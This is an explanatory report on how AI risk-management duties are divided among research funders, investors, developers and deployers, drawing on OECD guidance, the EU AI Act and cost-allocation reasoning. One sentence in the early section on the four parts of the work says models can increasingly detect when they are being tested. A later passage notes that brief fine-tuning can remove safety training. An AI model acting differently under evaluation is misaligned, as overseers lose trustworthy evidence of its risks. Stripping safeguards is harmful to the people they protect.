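# Dividing responsibility for AI risk management among funders, developers and deployers

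## What AI risk management requires and what it means to be responsible for it

AI risk management is the continuing work of identifying, analysing, reducing and governing the harms an AI system could cause. Those harms range from a medical tool missing an illness to a model helping someone build a weapon. One organisation rarely does all of this work, because it rarely makes and uses the whole system by itself. A public agency may pay for the early research, and investors may then back a company that grows out of it. The company trains a model, a software firm builds a product on the model, and a hospital uses the product on its patients. All of them belong to the system's value chain, which consists of the organisations that fund the system, supply inputs to it, work on it or use it. Each can help manage the risks but may assume that another organisation is doing so.

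Most definitions of risk management cover a single organisation. ISO 31000, the general international standard, defines it as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, points out this limit in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). It prefers the term "due diligence", which means checking for risks in one's business relationships as well as one's own activities, and acting on what one finds. Dividing duties among several organisations requires this wider view.

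### The four parts of the work

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, into four parts. It describes current practice without recommending policy. The four parts are easier to see in a narrower case. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) analyses a tool that predicts further illnesses in people with type 2 diabetes to help clinicians with diagnosis.

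Identifying risks means finding and describing them. A team building a clinical prediction tool might trace how a wrong prediction could affect a patient, and notice that the tool's training records all come from one hospital. Analysing and evaluating risks means working out how large each one is and comparing it with a limit. The team might run the tool on records from other hospitals and check the error rate against a maximum it set beforehand. Mitigating risks means putting controls in place, such as restricting the tool to the kinds of patient on whom it did well. Governing means connecting this work to the organisation's decisions and settling who does what. For example, a named manager has the authority to withdraw the tool, and clinicians know where to report a bad prediction.

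The work is a cycle, because a clinician's report, for example, may reveal a risk that nobody had identified. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well any of these risk management practices work in real use. They warn that a test that finds no problem does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little time or access, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision before release.

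### From the decision to fund to retirement

An AI system's lifecycle is the series of stages it passes through. The usual lists of these stages start after the system has been funded. Bengio and colleagues start with data collection. The OECD starts with planning and design, and counts providers of capital among the suppliers of inputs, alongside chip makers and cloud companies. These lists are reasonable for describing how engineers build a system, but they leave out the funding decision, which is the first point at which anyone can refuse or attach a condition. The table below therefore starts with funding, and it ends with a separate row for retirement.

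| Stage | What happens | Main risk decision |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A funder commits money to a project or company | Whether to pay for the work, and on what conditions |
| Planning and design | The developer settles the system's purpose and intended users | Which uses to build for and which to rule out |
| Data | Teams collect, clean and filter training data | What to leave out, such as private records or dangerous knowledge |
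| Training | The developer trains a new model or adapts an existing one | How capable a model to attempt |
| Testing | The developer or outside evaluators look for failures and misuse | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Release | The developer builds the model into a product or gives others access to it | Who gets access, how fast, and whether anyone may download the model |
| Use and monitoring | A deployer runs the system in its own work, and someone watches the results | Whether to continue, restrict or suspend |
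| Retirement | The developer or deployer withdraws the system | Whether any fix is good enough to bring it back |

Several of these decisions are matters of degree. The OECD suggests that a company that is unsure it can train a safe model at the planned scale could first train a smaller or weaker one, and could widen access to a finished system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. After a suspension, the OECD calls for extensive testing and a high bar for resuming, and it acknowledges that recovery may be impossible in extreme cases.

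In real projects, the stages in these rows overlap and can repeat, and different developers sometimes carry out different ones. A software firm that adapts somebody else's model, for example, returns to the training stage, knowing less than the original developer about what went into the model. Some decisions also rule out later ones. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, it cannot recall the copies, so it can retire only the version it hosts.

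AI models are hard to repair after deployment. Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing a model already in use disrupts the organisations that rely on it, and that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. Many deployers may then find the same fault without any of them being able to correct it.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for an AI system often mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates several senses of the word, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Three of these senses matter for dividing up risk management.

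An actor can have a duty to act that comes with its role and exists before anything has gone wrong. This duty may be a task, a moral requirement or a legal one. The corresponding question in the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, is "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

An actor may also have to answer for the result, which means explaining its conduct and accepting blame if the conduct was poor. According to Porter and colleagues, this applies only if the actor was a cause of the outcome, had a real choice, and could foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor failed to meet a duty or a general standard of care.

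Finally, an actor can be liable for harm, which means having to pay for it. Liability arises only after harm has occurred and depends on legal rules. Because the law can also impose punishment, Porter and colleagues group compensation and criminal sanctions together.

They treat causation as a separate, fourth sense and a precondition of liability. But Ryan and colleagues, a team with largely the same members, note that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. Under the law, employers sometimes pay for wrongs their employees commit, so tracing the cause of an accident does not settle who pays for it.

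A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a party can be responsible in one sense but not another. In 2018 a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The company had a duty to make the car safe, but according to Porter and colleagues it had neither fitted sufficient protections nor built a good safety culture. The safety driver had a duty to watch the road, and she was negligent. Both were answerable for their failures, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable.

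A company can be fined for its part in the misuse of an AI system it did not build. The US communications regulator fined the phone carrier Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, a case that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions in its analysis of AI supply chains. Lingo had not built the system that produced the voice, and the duties of the system's builder were separate from Lingo's fine.

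### The actors and what they can do

Any division of duties involves four kinds of organisation. Two are funders: research funders, which are public agencies or charities that give grants and take no ownership, and investors, which supply capital in return for ownership, revenue or repayment. A developer builds or substantially changes an AI model or system. A deployer, which some sources call an operator, uses a system in its own work. Laws make finer distinctions between these roles, and those distinctions sometimes differ from one law to another.

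One organisation can hold several roles at once. Uber was both developer and deployer of the car in Tempe. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) is also acting as a developer.

The role alone says little about what an organisation can actually achieve. That depends on control, leverage and capacity.

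Control is the power to change, restrict or stop a system directly. A developer can retrain its model or cut off a customer's access. A hospital can switch a tool off in its own wards, though it usually cannot repair the underlying model.

Leverage is the power to influence another organisation that has control, for example through contract terms or money. An investor does not filter training data, but it can make its next payment conditional on a testing plan. If a company has contributed to a harm through a business relationship, or is directly linked to the harm by that relationship, the OECD expects it to use whatever leverage it has, alone or with others, to bring about change. Leverage also changes over time. A research funder has the most before it signs the grant agreement and much less after the last payment.

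Capacity is the knowledge, staff, money and access an actor needs to carry out a duty. The OECD recognises that small firms may struggle to afford due diligence or to influence larger partners, but it still expects them to do it and encourages them to pool resources. Money does not buy every kind of capacity, since even an evaluator with excellent staff can do little with a model it is not allowed to examine.

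Different parties often hold these three powers. When NTIA collected public comments on this difficulty, some commenters wanted accountability to rest with developers, who make the critical early choices and have privileged knowledge of their models. Others pointed to deployers, because where and how a system is used shapes its actual effects. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. The developer of a diabetes tool cannot see every ward where it will run, and the hospital cannot see how the developer trained it, so a duty as broad as preventing wrong predictions does not belong wholly to either of them.

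### How duties fail

An actor who lacks the capacity or control to perform a duty will not carry it out, even if a contract assigns it to them. Porter and colleagues include achievability among their criteria for a proper duty. Their example of a bad duty is expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. Such duties only provide someone to blame. Researchers use the term "liability sink" for the nearest human operator who bears legal liability for a system's faults. A clinician who follows an incorrect recommendation from a diagnostic tool may be in this position, as the last safeguard after many decisions by other people.

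*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) examines companies in regulated industries that must manage risks their suppliers have built into the AI they use. A company may not know of a risk because the supplier withholds the information, probably for commercial reasons, or because the supplier is unaware of having created it. Other risks come from the way several suppliers' components interact, and appear only once the system is in use. A better contract could help when a supplier withholds information, but somebody must monitor the system in operation to catch risks that no supplier knows about. The paper proposes leaving primary responsibility with the regulated company while allocating duties according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

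Giving everybody the same duty causes the opposite failure. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people and groups contribute to an outcome that it becomes difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Some direct evidence of this in AI comes from a 2023 paper for which David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, which could leave harms elsewhere in the chain unattended. Such interviews show how engineers understand their jobs, but they don't measure how often harms go unaddressed as a result.

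*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find what failed or who can fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists this diffusion of responsibility, both within and between organisations, among nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary cases. If two firms have each assumed that the other is monitoring a product, they can fix the problem by assigning the monitoring to one of them.

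Ryan and colleagues give a more practical diagnosis, borrowed from earlier work on safety-critical systems. A responsibility can fail because nobody assigned it, because two actors both hold it, or because nobody told the actor meant to hold it. But overlap can also be deliberate. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe how layers of independent safeguards can stop a harm when one layer fails. A developer and a deployer who both test a diabetes tool, each on its own data, provide two such layers. But if each skips the test because the other is also responsible for testing, the tool has neither safeguard.

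Some philosophers are less troubled by gaps in responsibility, because a gap at least spares individuals from unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues reject this view because clear duties can also protect people. An engineer who can show that she did her part diligently has a defence. They also concede that nobody could document and link every decision that affects a system's safety. Their method models only the key relationships, so whoever divides the work must judge which ones are key.

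## Identifying the actors and the role each one holds

Anyone dividing the duties first needs a list of the organisations behind the system. The easiest way to build one is to start where the system affects people and work backwards. Suppose a firm sells a version of the diabetes tool that runs on another company's model. The list starts with the hospital that uses the tool, followed by the firm that sold it, the company that trained the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the data suppliers and whoever paid for the work. Contracts, invoices, licences and grant agreements are better evidence than an organisation's description of itself, because a firm that calls itself a research lab may be selling a medical product, and a self-described developer may only have rebranded another company's.

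The list of actors pairs each organisation with a plain verb for what it does to the system in question: trains, adapts, sells, hosts, uses or pays for. Each verb determines a role, so an organisation with three verbs has three roles. The same organisation may have a different role in another system.

### Three schemes for naming roles

Three public schemes offer ready-made roles, and they differ most in how they treat funders.

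In its guidance, the OECD sorts companies into three groups by activity. Group 1 supplies inputs, including data, code, chips, cloud computing and capital, so investors belong here. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, releases and operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them in its own business. The guidance is addressed to enterprises, and its examples of capital providers are financial institutions and venture capital, so a public agency or charity that gives grants has no obvious place in it. The OECD calls the groups "not rigid nor exclusive", so a bank that lends to an AI company and also uses AI to assess borrowers belongs in Groups 1 and 3.

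The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, attaches legal duties to roles. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* lists six under the Act's general term "operator": provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes the Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Funder is not one of the six roles, and paying for somebody else's work does not give a funder one of them. However, a funder that commissions a model and releases it under its own name is a provider, because the definition includes having a model developed.

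Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or education, and systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. Article 25 also covers outside suppliers of tools, services and components for high-risk systems, even if those suppliers are not operators.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework sorts actors by task, including design, development, deployment, operation and monitoring, testing, procurement, and governance. It lists "system funders" among its examples of design actors but gives them no category of their own. Many of its other examples are people or teams, such as data scientists and product managers, so the framework is more useful for assigning work within an organisation than for dividing it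 between organisations.

The table shows where the actors behind the diabetes tool would fall.

| Organisation and what it does | OECD | EU AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency that gave a research grant | No clear place | No role | Design, as a system funder |
| Venture capital fund that bought shares in the software firm | Group 1 | No role | Design, as a system funder |
| Cloud company that rents out the servers | Group 1 | Not an operator, but possibly a supplier under Article 25 | Third-party entity |
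| Company that trained the general-purpose model | Group 2 | Provider of the model | Development, as a third-party entity |
| Software firm that built the tool and sells it | Group 2 | Provider of the system | Design and development |
| Hospital that uses the tool on patients | Group 3 | Deployer | Operation and monitoring |

The OECD's groups are the best starting point for a list of actors because they cover the most kinds of organisation. The Act's roles can then show which of those organisations have legal duties in the EU. The two schemes use "deploy" differently. The OECD lists deploying among Group 2's activities and uses the word to mean getting a system out to users through any distribution channel, whereas the Act's deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

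Even the Act's six roles can be too coarse. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the law. For example, "provider" covers both the company that trains a model and the firm that builds it into a product. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. This helps when several firms work on one model, but it still leaves out funders.

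### How a deployer becomes a provider

Roles can change after a sale. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market. For example, a hospital group that rebrands a high-risk diabetes tool would become the tool's provider, although a contract can leave the duties with the original firm.

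It can also make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act. Retraining the tool on the hospital's own patients could qualify. The question will recur because AI systems change often, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, is still preparing guidelines on it. Until then, a deployer would benefit from recording each change and whether the provider had planned for it.

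Finally, it can make an ordinary system high-risk by changing the system's purpose. An employer does this when it uses a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, even if it doesn't change any code.

In each case, the new provider takes on the provider's duties, and the original one is no longer the provider of that system. The original provider must still hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the example could then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to carry them out.

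The seller's marketing may determine which of the two firms is the provider. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, summarises draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines define a system's intended purpose by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the seller presents the writing assistant as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, so the seller is already the provider of a high-risk system and the employer remains a deployer. If the seller's terms rule out hiring and the employer uses the assistant for hiring anyway, the employer becomes the provider. Whoever assigns the roles should therefore read the sales materials as well as the contract.

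Manufacturers can also become providers under Article 25. If a company sells a medical device under its own name with a high-risk AI system inside as a safety component, it is the provider of that system, even if another firm built it.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out a different test for general-purpose models. A firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models). Because such a change is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. According to its *General FAQ*, the firm becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one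 third of the original model's training compute.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate multiplies six by the number of the model's parameters and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

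6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the software firm trains the whole model further on 2 billion tokens of medical text, it uses 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.013% of the original compute. The model is the same size in both calculations, so the firm would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold.

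If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the line at one third of 10²³ FLOP, which is the Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, the line is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in this example is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so unless the Commission has designated it as having systemic risk, the lower line of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies.

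| Further training | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.013% | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.67% | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

Under the middle row, oddly, a firm that adds less than 1% to the original training can become a provider simply because it does not know how much training the original developer did. It should ask the developer for that figure before starting its own training.

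A firm that changes a model enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the heavier duties for such models. A firm whose changes fall below that threshold is not a provider of the model, but it can still be the provider of a system. For example, the software firm in the first row has no duties for the model but has all of the provider's duties for the diabetes tool.

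Compute is a crude measure of how much a modification matters. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, and its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rule remains in the Commission's FAQ, and the 2026 amendments to the Act did not replace it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to a separate AI Office FAQ, duties may also shift with operational control over the resulting system. A firm close to the one-third threshold should therefore not rely on compute alone to determine its duties.

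### Research and open-source release

The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

A university that develops the diabetes tool could lose these exclusions in stages. The Act does not apply while its researchers train and test the tool on stored records. Once they try it on patients in a clinic, they are testing in real-world conditions and can no longer rely on the exclusion for development, though they might still argue that the trial is purely scientific. That argument no longer holds once the hospital starts using the tool in routine care, because somebody has then put it into service, even if it is free. A spin-off company that sells the tool is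 a provider from its first sale.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in this example. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper for machine-learning researchers, argues that the Act applies in many more cases than they realise. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission text, mentions requests for clearer guidance on both exclusions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. A research funder could ask applicants to name the event that would end their exemption and the person who will watch for it. If a consortium plans to release a general-purpose model, the grant agreement should also name the provider, a role the Commission's guidelines usually give to the coordinator.

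According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or are subject to transparency duties. If the diabetes tool is high-risk, publishing its code does not exempt it.

An open-source provider of a general-purpose model need not write technical documentation for authorities or for the firms that build on its model, or appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that the exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model free of charge, and that the developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. Many open-weight models therefore do not qualify, for example because their licence allows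 only research use or requires very large companies to get separate permission. Models with systemic risk are also excluded, even if they meet these conditions.

### Which duties already apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that the regulation left in place the duties that already applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's text.

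| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; a duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, with until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
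| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; the marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

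Because Article 25 is among the postponed rules, an employer that uses a writing assistant to rank applicants does not yet become the provider of a high-risk system. A firm that crosses the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, however, is already its provider. The diabetes tool would come under the high-risk rules in August 2028 if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

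A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Two organisations running the same old version could therefore face different rules, so the list of actors should record when each system went on the market.

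### Roles that a list can miss

Companies frequently hold several roles under the Act, as Mayer Brown notes, and the most common mistake is to give each company only one. A company that trains a model, sells a chatbot based on it and uses that chatbot to screen its own job applicants is the provider of a model, the provider of a system and a deployer. It needs a line for each role, because different staff will do the work and different duties apply. The combination of roles can also change who supervises the company. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most others.

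Cloud companies are easy to leave out, since the Act has no role by that name. What a cloud company does determines whether it has one:

- If it only rents out servers, it is none of the six kinds of operator.
- If it sells another firm's AI system through its online marketplace, it may be a distributor.
- If it offers a model under its own name, it is a provider. Hosting a model that somebody else has uploaded does not make it one.

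A cloud company that only rents out servers may still be able to suspend a customer that breaks its terms, and its billing records may be the best evidence of how much compute a modification used. But it will often know little about what the customer is building. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools or services for it, covering the information and help the provider needs. That wording looks broad enough to include cloud services, but it is uncertain whether it covers plain computing capacity, and the Commission has not yet issued its guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

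Some investors supply technology as well as money. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, rented computing power to it and sold products that run on its models. A list that records only the investment would put Microsoft in the OECD's Group 1 and give it no role under the Act, although it is a provider of the products it sells under its own name. A supplier of computing power may be able to put pressure on a developer faster than an investor can, by restricting the service within hours. But the supplier could be reluctant to do this because it earns money from the developer's growth. Public funders can also hold two roles, as when an agency gives a project both a grant and time on a national supercomputer. The list then needs separate entries for the agency as a research funder and as a supplier of computing power.

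## Testing which actor should carry a duty

For most duties, a list of the actors involved with a system leaves several candidates. Five common tests for choosing between them are who has control, who has the knowledge, who profits, who contributed to the harm, and who can prevent it most cheaply. These tests often point to different organisations, and they work much better on a narrow duty than on a broad one. Nearly everyone behind the diabetes tool could do something about "patient safety", so the tests rule out hardly anybody, whereas only one or two of those actors could check the tool's error rate on a particular hospital's patients.

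### Control, knowledge and profit

The control test assigns a duty to whoever can change, restrict or stop the part of the system that creates the risk. Most regulators start from this test, which is sensible because an organisation without control can only ask somebody else to act. But an organisation can have control without having noticed the problem. For example, a cloud company could stop hosting a diabetes tool, but may not know that the tool misses kidney disease in older patients.

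Control also weakens when a system acts on its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* deals mainly with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. The organisation using an agent sets the goal, but the agent chooses the steps, can bring in other AI systems, and may behave differently as it is used. A hospital can switch off an agent that books follow-up appointments, but may not be able to predict what the agent will do next.

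The knowledge test gives the duty to whoever understands the risk best, but this knowledge is usually split between those who build a system and those who use it. The same paper adds that the firms in between, which adapt a model for a particular purpose, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

A strict knowledge test would also reward ignorance, since a firm could avoid a duty by not testing its product. Knowledge is easier to transfer than control. If a hospital lacks a list of its AI tool's known failures, the seller can send it one, and the hospital can then keep the duty.

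The paper cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that no one can coherently hold an actor accountable unless it has both knowledge and control at the same time. An organisation is likely to meet that standard only for a narrow duty. For example, the software firm knows and controls which records it used for training, and the hospital knows and controls which wards use the tool. Microsoft funded the project behind the paper, although the paper's main proposal, to extend regulation to AI suppliers, would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

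The profit test rests on the idea that it is fair for whoever gains from a risky product to bear the costs of making it safe. Profit also gives an actor the money to pay for safety work, but not the ability to do it. A venture capital fund may earn more from the diabetes tool than anyone else and still be unable to judge whether the tool has been tested well. Taken literally, the profit test would also excuse a university that gives its software away, a charity that funds research, and any AI company that is still losing money. The test is more useful for deciding who should pay for a duty than who should perform it. For example, the software firm could pay each hospital to run a check that only the hospital can run.

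### A rule based on information, capability and opportunity

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, combine several of these considerations in one rule. Their profile, which comes from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose models, and they wrote it mainly for the developers of the largest ones. Under the rule, an organisation should take responsibility for a risk management task in either of two situations:

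- It has enough information, capability or opportunity to develop capability to do something constructive about the risk.
- It has substantially more of these than the other organisations in the value chain.

Barrett and colleagues count this among their minimum expectations and recommend applying it throughout the rest of the work.

Comparing actors matters when none of them is well equipped. A developer may have only crude methods for finding out whether its new model could help somebody build a weapon, but the task is still the developer's because its customers have much less to work with. The words "opportunity to develop capability" close the loophole in the knowledge test, because a company that could hire testers cannot use its lack of them as an excuse. The same reasoning applies to funders, although the profile was not written for them, since a research agency whose staff cannot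 judge a testing plan could pay somebody who can.

The rule is more useful for identifying actors who could carry a duty than for choosing between them. A software firm and a hospital may both have enough information to test the diabetes tool, in which case both should, but somebody still has to decide who leads. The rule is also worded for a single organisation judging itself, so two companies could each sincerely conclude that the other has substantially more capability. Anyone using the rule to divide duties should therefore apply it to all the actors together, with evidence from each about its staff and access. The rule also leaves out cost.

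### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The OECD starts from a company's connection to an actual or potential harm. Its guidance distinguishes three levels of involvement and sets different expectations for each.

| Level | When it applies | What the OECD expects of the company | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred | A company trains a model on its subscribers' private data, and the model leaks the data |
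| Contributing | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with others', or they cause, facilitate or encourage somebody else to do so | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its part of the harm, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining risk | A company sells software for monitoring workers to a buyer with a reported fine for union-busting |
| Directly linked | A business partner is behind the harm, which is connected to the company's products, services or operations | Use its leverage, or build some, to get the partner to act | A company developing a skin cancer tool buys images from a supplier whose labellers suffer psychological harm |

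A contribution to harm counts only if it is substantial. The OECD gives the example of a second buyer of the monitoring software, an academic institution that buys it to study productivity and then also uses it to watch its own staff without their consent. In the OECD's view, the seller did not substantially facilitate this harm, because the stated use was unlikely to cause harm and the buyer did not look risky. That seems a little generous to the seller, since the software lacked the same safeguards in both cases. But the example shows that a seller's duties depend partly on what it could have found out about the customer.

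A company's level of involvement in a harm can change over time. If the developer of the skin cancer tool keeps buying images and does nothing about the labellers' conditions, it may go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it.

This test is particularly useful for investors, who usually have no control over a system and limited knowledge of it. The guidance builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* points out that the 2023 update of those guidelines names investee companies among a firm's business relationships. A fund that owns shares in the software firm would therefore normally be directly linked to harm from the diabetes tool. If the fund pressed the firm to launch the tool before the firm had finished testing it, the fund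 could arguably become a contributor, because it encouraged the conduct that led to the harm. The guidance does not clearly cover research funders, but they could still apply the test to themselves.

The OECD's standards are voluntary, and the effort they recommend is proportionate to a company's size, leverage, technical capability and involvement, and to the severity of the harm. The OECD adds that one enterprise's responsibility "should not be shifted to others". A software firm that contributed to a harm would therefore still be responsible for its own part, even if its contract assigned all responsibility to the hospital. The test's weakness is that it identifies everyone who has a responsibility but not who would do the work best. Two contributors to the same harm could both meet the OECD's expectations in ways that cost far more than necessary.

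### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, the burden should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. The idea comes from debates about compensation, but it works equally well for assigning duties in advance.

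Suppose a fault in the diabetes tool carries an expected loss of $2 million, which is the cost of the harm multiplied by its probability. The developer can remove the fault for $200,000. Each of the fifty hospitals that deploy the tool could instead add its own check for $30,000, or $1.5 million in total. If both measures work perfectly, the developer should remove the fault, because that costs $1.3 million less than the hospitals' checks.

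That answer does not depend on precise figures. The developer's repair would still be the better choice if it cost seven times the estimate, or if it removed only 40% of the expected loss. In the second case, the total would be $1.4 million, made up of $200,000 for the repair and $1.2 million of remaining loss.

But the developer may have no reason to make the repair. If the hospitals bear the losses, each faces an expected loss of $40,000 and would sensibly spend $30,000 to avoid it. Acting separately, fifty hospitals would spend $1.5 million in total, when the developer could make the repair for $200,000. If each hospital instead paid the developer an extra $4,000, that would cover the repair.

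In a variation of this example, the fault arises only from how three hospitals record their laboratory results, and the hospitals together could lose $2 million. The developer, which does not hold those records, would have to spend $400,000 to find the fault. The hospitals could deal with it for $90,000, so the duty moves to them.

This works only if the three hospitals know they have the fault. If nobody knows where it is, all fifty have to look, which costs $1.5 million, again more than having the developer do it. The hospitals are cheaper only if thirteen or fewer have to look. The developer might be able to narrow the search that far, at almost no cost, by publishing the data formats it designed the tool for.

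A funder can make a smaller contribution. Suppose the research agency behind the tool can pay an expert $20,000 to review the developer's testing plan before the agency signs the grant agreement, and the review cuts whatever expected loss would otherwise remain by 5%. On its own, the review would save $100,000 and leave an expected loss of $1.9 million, so it is clearly no substitute for the repair. Its value alongside the repair depends on how much of the loss the repair removes. A perfect repair would leave nothing for the review to reduce. If the repair removes only 70% of the original $2 million, $600,000 remains, and the review saves $30,000, which is more than its $20,000 cost.

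| Situation | Who acts | Cost of acting | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the tool itself | Nobody | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Fault in the tool itself | Fifty hospitals | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Fault in the tool itself | Developer | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Fault from three hospitals' data | Developer | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Fault from three hospitals' data | The three hospitals | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
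| Fault in the tool, repair removes 70% | Developer | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Fault in the tool, repair removes 70% | Developer and funder | $220,000 | $570,000 | $790,000 |

The gain in the last row is only $10,000, but the hospitals could not match it. Each hospital faces just $12,000 of the remaining loss, so a check costing $30,000 is no longer worthwhile. The review pays for itself when the other actors leave more than $400,000 of expected loss, so a funder deciding whether to commission one has to judge how likely the developer is to do its own part well.

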